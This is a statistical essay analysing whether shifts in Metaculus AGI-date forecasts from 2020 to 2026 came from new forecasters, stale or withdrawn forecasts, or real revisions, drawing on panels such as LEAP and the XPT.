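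Alexander wasn't convinced that these results justified cutting the expected wait from twenty years to ten. He didn't think they were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he counted four or five equally exciting results over the previous decade. He suggested that fear might have contributed. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central topic. Early that month its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had posted that he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Alexander said the post contained little new about dates but had frightened people, including him. He worried about an information cascade, in which members of a close-knit group take each other's alarm as evidence. A public debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already moved a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points,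 but Alexander didn't know whether fear could move a forecast this far.

AllAmericanBreakfast, a commenter under Leong's post, estimated that 60 people had joined the question in the previous few days, making the pool about 20% larger. The commenter suspected that the papers and the alarm had drawn them in, and couldn't tell whether their forecasts were thoughtful or just followed the crowd. Basil Halperin, another commenter, asked whether the forecast fell because people revised their views or because different people were forecasting. He thought that either would be informative, and that a real-money market would treat them alike.

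Halperin's distinction also applies to the other explanations. PaLM could have persuaded established forecasters to revise their forecasts, or it could have brought in people who already expected AGI soon but had never forecast it on Metaculus. The same is true of Yudkowsky's post. Even if we knew which event set off the fall, we would still need to know whether it changed forecasters' minds or brought in new ones.

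### How much weight the newcomers had

Halperin found that the question had 284 forecasters a month before Leong's post and 354 on the day of it, so 70 people had joined. These newcomers were a fifth of the pool. If they were the last to forecast and none of the earlier 284 forecast again, the rule that favours recent forecasts would have given the newcomers about 87% of the weight, and they could have set the new date almost by themselves.

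If 70 of the earlier forecasters also came back that month, and their forecasts were evenly mixed in with the newcomers', the 140 together held nearly 99% of the weight and the newcomers held about half. If the 70 came back after all the newcomers had forecast, the newcomers held about 11%. Halperin's counts are consistent with any of these cases.

We can also ask what the newcomers must have believed for the median to reach 2036 without anybody revising. This requires an estimate of the probability that the earlier pool gave to AGI by 2036. Stretching the curve of 20 April so that its median falls in October 2042 gives just under 40%. I round this up to 40%, which favours the explanation that newcomers did it all. To bring the pooled probability up to 50%, the newcomers would have needed the following:

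| Earlier forecasters who returned and entered the same forecast again | Newcomers' share of the weight | Average probability of AGI by 2036 that the newcomers would have needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 51% |
| 20 | 73% | 54% |
| 70 | 49% | 60% |
| 140 | 33% | 70% |
| All 284 | 20% | 91% |

In the first three rows, the newcomers only have to expect moderately faster AI progress than the old pool did. On 20 April the whole community's curve gave nearly 60% to AGI by 2036, so a group of newcomers at 51% to 60% is easy to believe. The last row is hard to believe because it requires 70 newcomers to average 91%. If all 284 earlier forecasters came back, at least some of them must have revised their forecasts. Newcomers alone can therefore plausibly explain the drop only if few of the earlier forecasters returned.

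(The table assumes that Metaculus used its present weights in 2022. Its guidance at the time described the same behaviour: a question with n forecasters needs about √n new forecasts before the community prediction changes much.)

There is weak evidence that a few earlier forecasters did return. When the question had 298 forecasters, just under 18 forecasts had come in over the previous week, and the median had gone from 2043 to 2039. The count had grown by only 14 from Halperin's starting figure of 284, so at least two or three of those forecasts probably came from people who had forecast before, though they could also have come from newcomers who forecast twice. Together, that week's forecasts carried about 40% of the weight. Another 56 people then joined before 12 April, while the median moved from 2039 to 2036. If nobody else forecast in those days, these 56 held about 81% of the weight.

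Earlier forecasters probably reacted to the news too, since they presumably followed the field and had the same reason as newcomers to look at the question again. But some may not have updated their forecasts, because updating takes effort and brings little reward when the question may stay open for decades.

The history of Metaculus's unweighted curve would narrow this down. If the whole pool had revised its forecasts, the unweighted probability of AGI by 2036 would have risen by about ten points, like the weighted one. If only the newcomers had moved the date, it would have risen by two to four points in the first three rows of the table. A rise that small would show that most of the 354 people had not changed their forecasts, but it would not show whether the recent forecasters were new.

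### After ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. A reading from just before this period comes from Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, who compared Metaculus with a forecasting tournament that closed on 31 October 2022. The readings from 2020 to 2023 are:

| Date | Weak AGI: median | Weak AGI: forecasters | General AI: median | Source |
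| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 | – | The Decoder |
| About March 2022 | Oct 2042 | 284 | mid-2057 | The Decoder; count from Leong |
| 12 Apr 2022 | 2036 | 354 | – | Leong |
| 18 Apr 2022 | 2033 | – | – | Astral Codex Ten |
| 20 Apr 2022 | 2032 | – | 2045 | Gaensbauer |
| 31 Oct 2022 | 2028 | – | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | 747 | Oct 2031 | The Decoder |

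Most of the fall came before ChatGPT. The weak AGI median dropped by roughly 17 years between early spring 2022 and spring 2023, and all but two or three of those years had gone by the end of October 2022. The general AI median dropped by 26 years, about 17 of them by the end of October. ChatGPT users who then discovered Metaculus can't have caused those earlier drops.

Counting in years understates the later drops, though, because a date that is already close has little room to move. On 31 October 2022 the median for weak AGI was between five and six years away, and by spring 2023 it was under three. The median for general AI went from about 17 years away to eight and a half. Both waits roughly halved in about five months, the same proportion by which the wait for weak AGI shrank in April 2022. That the two medians moved together suggests a common cause, which could be established forecasters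 revising both forecasts or the same new people forecasting on both questions.

The forecaster count is less informative here than for April 2022. The weak AGI question gained 393 people between 12 April 2022 and spring 2023, but we don't know how many of them joined after ChatGPT came out. Knowing that would hardly help, because in a pool of 747 the newest 36 forecasts have half the weight and the newest 100 have about 86%. To tell whether newcomers set the January 2026 date, we would need to know how many of the last 100 people to forecast were forecasting on this question for the first time.

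The number of newcomers also doesn't predict which way the date moves. About 33 people a month joined the weak AGI question in the year to spring 2023, and the median date moved about 15 years earlier. Over the next 27 months, people joined at about 34 a month, bringing the total on Metaculus to 1,663 forecasters in July 2025, and the median moved later, from January 2026 to May 2027. Some of that delay only reflects time passing without a qualifying system, but the 916 people who joined in those months clearly didn't move the date earlier, as the arrivals of 2022 may have done. So if newcomers moved the median in 2022, it was because of who they were and what had brought them there.

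The general AI question shows how unstable these curves were even without a famous product release. Its median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022 and July 2043 in September. I can't easily think of news that summer that would have persuaded the same group of forecasters to add seven years. A few dozen recent forecasts that leaned early in July and late in September would be enough to move the median that far. I suspect something like this happened, though the forecasts could have come from newcomers or regulars.

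Hadshar's comparison shows that groups of forecasters can differ by decades at the same moment, so newcomers could have differed from the old pool by enough to matter. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) gave a median of 2060 for an "advanced AI" system, and the tournament's experts gave 2046. The criteria were harder than those for weak AGI, which Metaculus users expected in 2028, and easier than those for general AI, which they expected in 2040. The superforecasters' date was 20 years later than the Metaculus date for general AI, even though general AI was the harder target. If a few dozen of these superforecasters had entered their dates on the general AI question in November 2022, the published median would have been years later, even though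 no one had changed their mind.

The XPT also shows how a composition effect can lead to real revisions. One reason its teams gave for expecting AI sooner was that other forecasts had recently moved earlier. Someone who revises their forecast because the Metaculus curve fell has changed their mind, even if the fall came entirely from new forecasters.

People debated the cause again in March 2023. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), posted on the 24th, reported that weak AGI was now forecast to be a little over two years away and general AI about ten. In another thread on the post, readers discussed a plot of the general AI median, which rose through 2021 and then dropped steeply. One reader placed the turn in December 2021 and was puzzled, because Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 came months later. Another thought the data were too noisy to date the turn to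 a month, because some readings from early 2022 gave later dates than those from late 2021. This commenter also suggested that chain-of-thought prompting, a way of getting language models to reason in steps, might have contributed, as it had begun to attract attention around then.

The weak AGI question supports the idea that the decline began earlier. Its median had already fallen from 2047 in October 2021 to about 2043 before the influx of newcomers in April 2022. The newcomers can't have started that decline, though they may have sped it up.

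The same thread contains a rare first-hand account of a change of mind. Some argued that people who understood the field should have expected GPT-4 since GPT-3 and had no reason to update now. One commenter replied that, for most people, the news was the public release. Before then, the commenter said, talk of AGI had sounded like the hype for crypto scams, and only using the models could show that GPT-4 worked where IBM's Watson had not. This is a plausible reason for someone to change their mind long after the underlying research. But someone with this experience might equally have first come to Metaculus in 2023, and the commenter didn't mention having forecast there at all.

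### What the top forecasters expected

If newcomers alone had caused the fall, people with a long record on the site should still have given dates in the 2040s in the summer of 2022. A relevant Metaculus question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), opened in July 2020. Users predicted the date that top forecasters would give, two years later, for the first AGI. The answer should be compared with the weak AGI median, because the general AI question did not exist yet and the wording ("developed and demonstrated") matches the original text of the weak AGI question.

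The question resolved to June 2030, the top forecasters' date on 1 July. That date falls between the weak AGI medians of 2032 on 20 April 2022 and 2028 at the end of October. The site's best forecasters evidently agreed with the published curve after its fall, which doesn't fit the explanation that excitable newcomers pulled the curve away from them.

The 81 people who forecast on the question did not expect this. Their median was May 2035, and they gave only a 25% chance to a date before May 2031. The question closed on 26 April 2022, two weeks after Leong's post, when the weak AGI median had already reached 2032. If all 81 had kept their forecasts in line with that median, they would probably have forecast an earlier date. The gap suggests that many of them had forecast months or years before and hadn't updated since. The same may have been true of many of the 284 people on the weak AGI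 question.

I wouldn't put too much weight on the June 2030 figure. It is unclear who counted as a top forecaster, and the group may have been small or have included people who rarely forecast on AI. More importantly, the figure only shows what they thought at one time. The median for the whole community was about 2032 in August 2020, so some of the top forecasters may have expected AGI around 2030 all along, even as the median drifted to 2047. In that case the fall of April 2022 brought the community prediction back to theirs, and they had changed their minds no more than the newcomers had. A forecast from the same people in, say, October 2021 would show whether this is what happened.

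### The sign-ups of early 2025

The largest influx in Metaculus's history came in early 2025. More than 17,000 people registered for a forecasting contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, over ten times as many as the year before, according to Metaculus. Another contest, run with Scott Alexander, had over 3,000 forecasters, twice the previous year's turnout. Thousands of Brazilians joined within a few days, around the launch of a Portuguese-language tournament. Every day for a week, the site broke its record for either new forecasters or total forecasts.

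Few of these people can have forecast on the AGI questions. Even if all 242 people who joined the general AI question between its February and August copies had come from the two contests, they would be about 1% of the 20,000 registrations. The share of individuals could be a little higher, since some people probably entered both contests. The weak AGI question gained 140 forecasters between an undated copy, probably from 2024, and July 2025. A contest entrant who wanted to win prizes had no reason to spend time on a question that might not resolve for decades.

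Still, 242 newcomers are enough to set the general AI date if they forecast last, and that date moved later over those months. In April 2022, the weak AGI date moved earlier as people joined. If newcomers caused both moves, the dates may have moved in opposite directions because the newcomers came for different reasons. People who came in 2022 because of PaLM or Yudkowsky's post had just seen a reason to think AGI was close, unlike people who came for a contest on economics and politics and then visited the AGI page. This is a guess, which Metaculus could test by checking its records for how many of the 242 had registered for a contest.

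The weak AGI question now has about 1,800 forecasters, and about four-fifths of them joined after April 2022. If none of the 354 forecasters it had then had forecast since, their combined weight today would be less than a billionth of the total, so the current forecast date reflects their opinions only to the extent that they forecast again.

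## What happens to the curve when early forecasters leave?

People who forecast the date of AGI on Metaculus can leave in three ways. They can lose interest and leave their forecast standing, withdraw it themselves, or stay inactive for so long that Metaculus withdraws it for them. We can't infer what they now believe from any of these, and each affects the community prediction differently.

### Fading out

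In a survey such as the SPF, someone who misses a round drops out of the average at once. On Metaculus, the last forecast of someone who stops visiting stays in the average but loses weight as other people forecast. In a pool of 1,800, it has about half of its original weight after 60 other people have forecast, about a tenth after 200 and about 1% after 400.

How quickly an old forecast loses weight depends on how many people forecast after it. The weak AGI question gained roughly 126 forecasters between the end of August 2025 and late July 2026. At that rate, newcomers alone would halve a forecast's weight in about five months, and returning forecasters would shorten that. By July 2026, forecasts left untouched since August 2025 could have had at most about a fifth of the total weight.

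### Forecasts for years that have passed

A standing forecast keeps the shape its owner gave it, even after some of its dates have gone by. Suppose someone in January 2020 spread the probability of AGI evenly from the start of 2020 to the start of 2060, then never returned. By the start of 2026, 15% of that probability lies in six years that passed without AGI. A second person now joins and spreads probability evenly from 2026 to 2066. If the two have equal weight, the pooled median depends on what happens to the old forecast:

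| The 2020 forecast | Pooled median |
| --- | --- |
| Stays as its owner entered it | Start of 2043 |
| Its owner returns and removes only the years that have passed | May 2044 |
| Its owner withdraws it | Start of 2046 |

The stale forecast makes the pooled date 1.4 years too early, even by its owner's reasoning. Withdrawing it makes the date three years later. Only 1.4 of those years correct the error, and the other 1.6 are a composition effect, because the group has lost the person who expected AGI sooner.

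Metaculus's published weighting rule reduces the influence of stale forecasts but doesn't correct their curves. The copies of the question page show that Metaculus doesn't remove the part of the pooled curve that lies in the past. In July and August 2025, the weak AGI page still gave a 0.1% chance that the system had arrived before March 2020, the earliest date on the question's scale. This 0.1% may only be the site's required minimum, and it is too small to affect the median.

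The quartiles suggest that far more than 0.1% of the probability was on past dates. On 31 August 2025, the community put 25% of its probability before 9 January 2026, which was 131 days away, and the next 25% in the 465 days after that. If none of the first 25% was on past dates, forecasters thought AGI was about three and a half times as likely to arrive on an average day in the first period as on an average day in the second. Few people can have believed that. If they thought every day in both periods equally likely, only 7 of the first 25 percentage points belonged to the coming 131 days, and the other 18 were on past dates. Even if they thought days in the first period were twice as likely, 11 points were on past dates.

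Old forecasts can't account for most of this. The weak AGI question had 1,523 forecasters in the undated copy, probably from 2024, and 1,674 at the end of August 2025. Forecasts that hadn't been updated since the earlier copy had at most 14% of the weight by then. If they were distributed like the community's curve in that copy, which put a quarter of its probability before Christmas 2025, they contributed at most 3 or 4 percentage points.

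Some of those were probably several months old, but the way people enter forecasts may matter more. Metaculus builds each user's curve from logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped with a tail on each side. The scale for weak AGI starts in March 2020, so a wide curve that peaks in 2026 or 2027 can easily put probability on years that have already passed. Forecasters have to narrow the left side by hand to avoid this, and some may not notice or bother.

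Readers can correct the median if they know how much probability the curve puts on dates that have already passed. If that share is E, the median, given that AGI has not arrived yet, is the date where the curve reaches (1 + E)/2. In August 2025 the share was 11 to 18 points, so the corrected median is where the curve reaches about 55.5% to 59%. The curve rises from 50% to 75% over 1,143 days, and if it rose steadily over that range, the corrected median would be eight to fourteen months after the published one of April 2027, between the end of 2027 and mid-2028. The true gap is probably smaller, since the curve is likely to be steeper just after its median than further out.

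Stale forecasts pull the median towards early dates, but they also preserve old opinions, which can pull it the other way. Someone who forecast weak AGI in October 2021, when the median was 2047, and then left would have pulled the median later as it fell in 2022, until newer forecasts outweighed theirs. Someone who copied the community's curve in spring 2023, when the median was January 2026, would by now have more than half of their probability on dates that have passed. Removing many old forecasts at once could therefore move a median in either direction, depending on when the people who left had made them.

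### What a withdrawal changes

The effect of a user's withdrawal depends on how recently they forecast. The newest person in a pool of 1,800 has 1.2% of the weight, so their withdrawal can change the pooled probability at the median by at most 0.6 percentage points. On the general AI question in August 2025, a change of that size would have moved the median date by one to three months. If the thirty newest forecasters all withdrew, their 30% of the weight would shift back to people who had forecast earlier.

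Withdrawals at the other end of the queue have the opposite effect. Suppose the 900 people who forecast least recently all withdraw. Together they had almost no weight, but their withdrawal changes the weights of the others, because weights depend on position in the queue. With only 900 forecasts left, the weight drops more steeply from one place to the next, and the share held by the newest 40 forecasters rises from 38% to 50%. The published date moves towards their forecasts, even though none of the remaining forecasters has changed theirs.

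This also makes the community prediction more sensitive. Half the weight now belongs to 40 people instead of 57, so a smaller burst of new forecasts can move the date. If Metaculus ever removed its dormant forecasts, the curve would probably fluctuate more, and someone comparing its movements before and after could wrongly conclude that opinion had become more volatile.

### The rule change of June 2025

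On 18 June 2025, Metaculus published a staff notice titled *Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal*. It drew 70 comments, while none of the other 29 posts on the site's news page between February and October that year drew more than 38. The title suggests that some version of automatic withdrawal already existed.

Under the rule on Metaculus's current help page, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. Users get a reminder email first and can change the percentage in their account settings. Metaculus says the rule is meant to limit the harm that stale forecasts do to users' scores and to the community prediction. A user can reaffirm a forecast after it lapses, but the days in between don't count towards their score. This is a burden for people with forecasts on hundreds of questions, who would have to keep returning to each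 one. We can tell from the number of comments that users cared about the change, but not how many opposed it.

The default period is about 18 years on both AGI questions, because it is a tenth of a question's lifetime and both stay open until about the start of 2200. A forecast made in January 2020 and left untouched would lapse in January 2038. On a question that stays open for a year, untouched forecasts lapse after about five weeks.

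The help page doesn't specify whether the rule applies to forecasts made before it existed. This makes no difference yet on the AGI questions, because the default is 18 years. Even if Metaculus counted from the day of each forecast, about 3% of the question's lifetime had passed since the oldest one by June 2025.

Users who chose a much lower percentage could have had their AGI forecasts lapse sooner. At 1%, a forecast on either question lapses after about 1.8 years. But the percentage is an account setting, so it presumably applies to the user's other questions too. On a question open for one year, 1% is less than four days, and few people would want to reaffirm their forecasts that often.

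Automatic withdrawal could have removed many AGI forecasts in 2025 only if the rule in force then was much stricter than the one on the help page, for example with a fixed limit of a year or two. Even a strict rule would probably not have produced the later dates that autumn. Between 31 August and 30 October 2025, the weak AGI median moved six months later. If Metaculus had removed the oldest 1,100 of about 1,700 forecasts in that time, the newest 32 forecasters would have gone from a third of the weight to half. To delay the median by six months, the pooled probability of weak AGI by about the median date has to fall by about four points. The newest 32 would therefore have had to give a probability more than 20 points lower than everyone else's, which is possible but would be a remarkable gap.

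The timing also gives little support to the rule change as an explanation. In the six weeks from 18 July, a month after the announcement, the weak AGI median moved earlier by thirteen days. The general AI median moved later by more than two years between the February and August copies, but the 242 people who joined in that period could have caused this without any withdrawals. There are no readings from just before or just after 18 June that would separate the effect of new forecasters from that of withdrawals.

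### Did people revise instead?

Forecasters changing their minds is a simpler explanation for the autumn delay, and some prominent forecasters publicly pushed their dates back in 2025. Part of the delay only reflects the two months that passed between the readings. If the people with most of the weight had only removed those two months from their curves, the weak AGI median would have moved about two and a half months later. If they had thought each day in September and October twice as likely as the average day in the following year, it would have moved nearly five months. Removing any other probability they had left on past dates would have moved it further.

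The notice about stale forecasts could still have contributed indirectly, by prompting some users to return to their old questions and correct dates that had passed. The delay would then consist of real revisions, but ones prompted by a change to the site rather than by news about AI. This is only a conjecture.

The question page has little information about forecasters' reasons. Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question and vote on how strongly each one affects the answer. On Metaculus's copy from 30 October 2025, the factors with the most votes on the weak AGI question were a war between China and Taiwan (27 votes) and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna (22). A factor about reliable AI agents had one vote, and two about the supply of computing power had none.

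Metaculus's own history of the forecaster counts and curves would do better, because each explanation should leave a different pattern:

| Cause of the later date | Number of standing forecasts | Unweighted curve | Published curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus removes many old forecasts | Falls sharply, perhaps in one day | Can jump at the same moment | Moves towards the newest forecasters, usually by little |
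| Recent forecasters withdraw | Falls a little | Barely moves | Moves towards older forecasts |
| Established forecasters revise | Stays level | Moves in proportion to how many revise | Moves more, because revised forecasts count as new |
| Newcomers arrive | Rises | Moves slowly | Can move quickly |

The unweighted curve is the most useful column for checking the effect of the rule change. Removing 1,100 of 1,700 forecasts would take away nearly two-thirds of its weight in one step, but only about 0.03% of the weight in the published curve. If the number of standing forecasts didn't drop in the summer or autumn of 2025, the rule change can be ruled out as a direct cause. Calculating the date with the lost forecasts restored would require the individual records, including when each forecast ended.

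### Who stops forecasting?

There appear to be no published figures for how long Metaculus forecasters keep updating their forecasts, on the AGI questions or in general. The nearest evidence is in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. One person made 34% of the 9,230 forecast updates in the data, and the three most active people made 51%. The data apparently come from a different site, since a reply says that Metaculus is probably slightly better in this respect.

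If updating on the AGI questions is even half as concentrated, most of the 1,800 people who forecast on them have probably done so once or twice and left. Only each person's latest forecast counts, so someone who updates every day never has more than 1.2% of the weight. But a few dozen people who each update about once a month can remain among the most recent forecasters for years, and when few newcomers arrive, they largely determine the predicted date.

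Metaculus also tries to bring people back. In *New Global Notifications Keep You Current*, christian announced that users could choose to be notified whenever the community prediction moved by at least 10% on any question they had forecast. These notifications go out just after the curve moves, so when newcomers cause a jump, many earlier forecasters may return. Their new forecasts then count as recent, whether or not they agree with the new date. A month later, it would be hard to tell from the curve who started the move.

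We also don't know whether the people who leave expected AGI earlier or later than those who stay, and either is plausible. People who gave AGI an even chance by 2024 might stay away after the year passed without it, while people who expect it in 2080 have little reason to check the page every few months. The only hint from Metaculus itself is the question about top forecasters' views in 2022, where people who had probably stopped updating gave later dates than active forecasters. But they had made their forecasts before a sharp fall in the median, and since 2023 the weak AGI median has mostly moved later.

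## Do the same people change their forecasts when they are followed over time?

Comparing the same people's forecasts at two dates removes the effect of turnover, so any difference comes from people changing their forecasts. Metaculus does not publish such a comparison for its AGI questions. Better records exist for other groups of forecasters, although most of these groups answered slightly different questions.

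### Forecasters who published more than one date

In April 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools, charted how individual AGI forecasts had moved since 2023. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks individuals because aggregates such as Metaculus can move when the mix of forecasters changes. It includes only people who had published at least two forecasts with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. The forecasts also had to define AGI in roughly the same way, as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans.

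Thirteen people qualified. They include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and several researchers known mainly for their AI forecasts, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The chart also has one line for FutureSearch's own forecast and one for Metaculus.

Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these people moved their AGI forecasts earlier, except for a few, such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved later, as did Metaculus, and only the writer Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new forecast moved earlier, including FutureSearch's author.

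In 2025, several named people moved their forecasts in the same direction as the Metaculus dates. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, said in January 2026 that many people had pushed their dates back over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. Murray gave no count, and FutureSearch's count covers a small group that its author chose by hand.

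The author picked people whose track records he rated highly and left out most famous names in AI, who rarely give specific dates or update them. Four of the thirteen (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Nikola Jurkovic) worked together at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The forecasters read each other's work and react to the same product releases, so a shared shift in their forecasts is much weaker evidence than the same shift among thirteen independent forecasters.

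People on the chart define AGI differently, and some changed their own definition from one forecast to the next. The author accepted both "99% of remote work can be automated" and a "superhuman coder" as close enough to AGI. Someone who forecast the first in 2023 and the second in 2026 would appear to have moved their forecast earlier even if their beliefs hadn't changed, because AI will presumably master coding before nearly all remote work.

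The author also rounded the date of every forecast to one of four points: 2023 or before, early 2025, late 2025, and April 2026. A forecast from January 2026 therefore appears under late 2025, which matters because the reversal happened around then. If someone pushed their AGI date back in January 2026, the chart counts that as a 2025 delay, and the group that moved in 2026 looks more unanimous than it was.

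The confidence intervals are the least reliable part of the chart. People had stated their uncertainty in different ways, and the author had to guess or extrapolate to convert everything into 80% intervals. The direction in which the medians moved doesn't depend on these conversions. But we can't learn from the chart whether people became more or less sure, and a change in certainty can by itself move a pooled median like the one on Metaculus.

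Todd, the exception in 2025, has since checked his own forecast. In March 2025 he projected where AI would be by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that he had projected progress that was too slow. This supports the direction in which he revised his forecast, but it is evidence from only one person.

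### A panel that answers when it is asked

People on FutureSearch's chart chose when to publish a new forecast, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. Panelists get the same questions whether or not their opinions have changed. The panel consists of AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters, with members of the public as a comparison.

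The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a question that the institute asked in its first wave, in the summer of 2025, and repeated in its eighth, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, not when AGI will arrive. Panelists answered using statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. They divided their probability among the levels, and the institute calculated each person's expected level.

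Altogether, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Their averages, with those of the public, were:

| Group | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most people (74%) ended within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, or roughly 40 and 29 people. These larger changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Even a one-level change could be substantial, such as going from expecting AI to be comparable to the credit card to expecting it to be comparable to electricity.

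The rise in the averages is small but real for these people, since it is larger than chance would typically produce. The shares above fit a bell curve in which individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The panel began with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 people were experts. With that many people, chance alone would typically move the experts' average by about 0.06, but it rose by 0.20. The superforecasters' rise is also more than three times what chance would typically produce.

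The institute also looked at each person's modal forecast, the level they gave the highest probability. Among the matched experts, the share whose modal forecast was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common modal forecast went from "technology of the decade" (38% of them in wave 1) to "technology of the century" (43% in wave 8). These changes sound larger than a fifth or two-fifths of a level, but a very small revision can change a person's modal forecast. For example, someone who gives 34% to level 7 and 33% to level 8 changes category by moving one point from level 7 to level 8.

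The full sample of experts, including those who answered only one of the two waves, moved in the same direction. In wave 1, the average expert gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040 and a 32% chance that it would reach at least level 9. In wave 8, those figures were 70% and 35%. Each percentage point added to the chance of reaching a given level raises the expected level by 0.01, so these two changes add 0.10, half of the matched experts' rise. Changes at other levels could have made up the other half or offset part of this increase. Turnover evidently didn't reverse the direction of the change, but we can't tell from these figures whether it affected the size.

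This question is only loosely linked to the date of AGI, because a panelist could raise the expected effect of AI in 2040 when companies adopt it faster, without changing their AGI date. The institute did ask about AGI in wave 8, and defined it strictly as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. If the institute asks the same people again, it will have a matched panel on the date of AGI itself.

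More waves would also help to separate real changes of opinion from noise, which two waves can't do. People's answers vary a little even when their opinion stays the same, so some of the 69 large changes are probably noise. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, asking a consistent panel repeatedly may help to separate the two. A third answer would help because noise tends to reverse. If every answer is a fixed belief plus a random error, someone whose second answer was too high by chance will probably give a lower third one, and across the panel the change from the first answer to the second will have a correlation of about −0.5 with the change from the second to the third. If people have really changed their minds, the third answer should stay near the second.

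### Before and after ChatGPT

FutureSearch's chart and LEAP provide little evidence about the largest moves in the Metaculus curves, which happened in 2022 and early 2023. The closest thing to a panel from that period is the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. It closed a month before ChatGPT came out. From November 2022 to February 2023, the organisers gave participants a follow-up survey that included questions on AGI.

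Among the superforecasters who answered the survey, the tournament median was a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the survey, the superforecasters' median was a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. As a before-and-after comparison, these results are strange, because the superforecasters gave a lower probability for a date twenty years later, just as ChatGPT was released.

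The most likely explanation is that the questions differ. The survey's organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as such a system would. Bostrom might well announce AGI long before AI reaches that point. The circumstances also differed, since tournament participants worked in teams and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and good explanations, while the survey offered neither teams nor rewards.

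Wording makes a large difference even within the survey. Hadshar notes that about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at one half or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The same people answered both questions, and two extra years can't explain a gap of that size. Asking one question in 2022 and the other in 2023 would have made it look as if many people had changed their minds.

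The organisers asked one question in the same words both times: whether world economic output will ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. For comparability, Hadshar restricts the tournament medians to people who also answered the survey:

| Group | Tournament median (people) | Survey median (people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
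| AI experts only | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The AI experts' apparent shift towards scepticism, from 25% to 5%, could come entirely from people who were new to the question. At most five of the 23 had forecast on it in the tournament, and the other 18 or more answered it for the first time in the survey. The restriction removes people who dropped out before the survey but not those who first answered this question then, so the table does not compare the same group at both times.

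Dropout also mattered, because the experts who did not return had, on the whole, expected faster growth. The tournament median on the growth question was 19% for all experts who forecast on it and 16.9% for those who later answered the survey. With only ten people left, the two-point difference may be due to chance, but a matched panel can't correct for dropout by itself.

The superforecasters' median hardly moved, and they are the largest group, so the XPT contains no sign that ChatGPT changed their forecasts. This is weak evidence about their AGI dates, because some of them answered the survey before ChatGPT's release and some after it, and because someone could move their AGI date from 2060 to 2050 without changing their answer to a question about explosive growth by 2100.

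### Two forecasters who gave their reasons

A panel can show that people changed their forecasts, but usually not why. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their reasons with each revision, so readers can check whether new evidence arrived or the two forecasters changed how they measure the distance to their target.

In April 2025 they and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents take over programming and AI research in 2027. In January 2026 newspapers reported that they had moved the date later. Antena 3 reported that the forecast for AI that programs on its own had gone from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles had compared its old most likely year with a new median.

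A forecaster's most likely date for AGI and their median date can be years apart. Suppose that in April 2025 someone forecast the wait for AGI with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and gave it a median of four years and a spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) of 0.8. The most likely date would be 4 × e^(−0.64) years away, or about two years, in spring 2027. The median would be in spring 2029. A journalist who quotes the most likely date one year and the median the next will report a two-year delay, though the forecaster hasn't changed anything.

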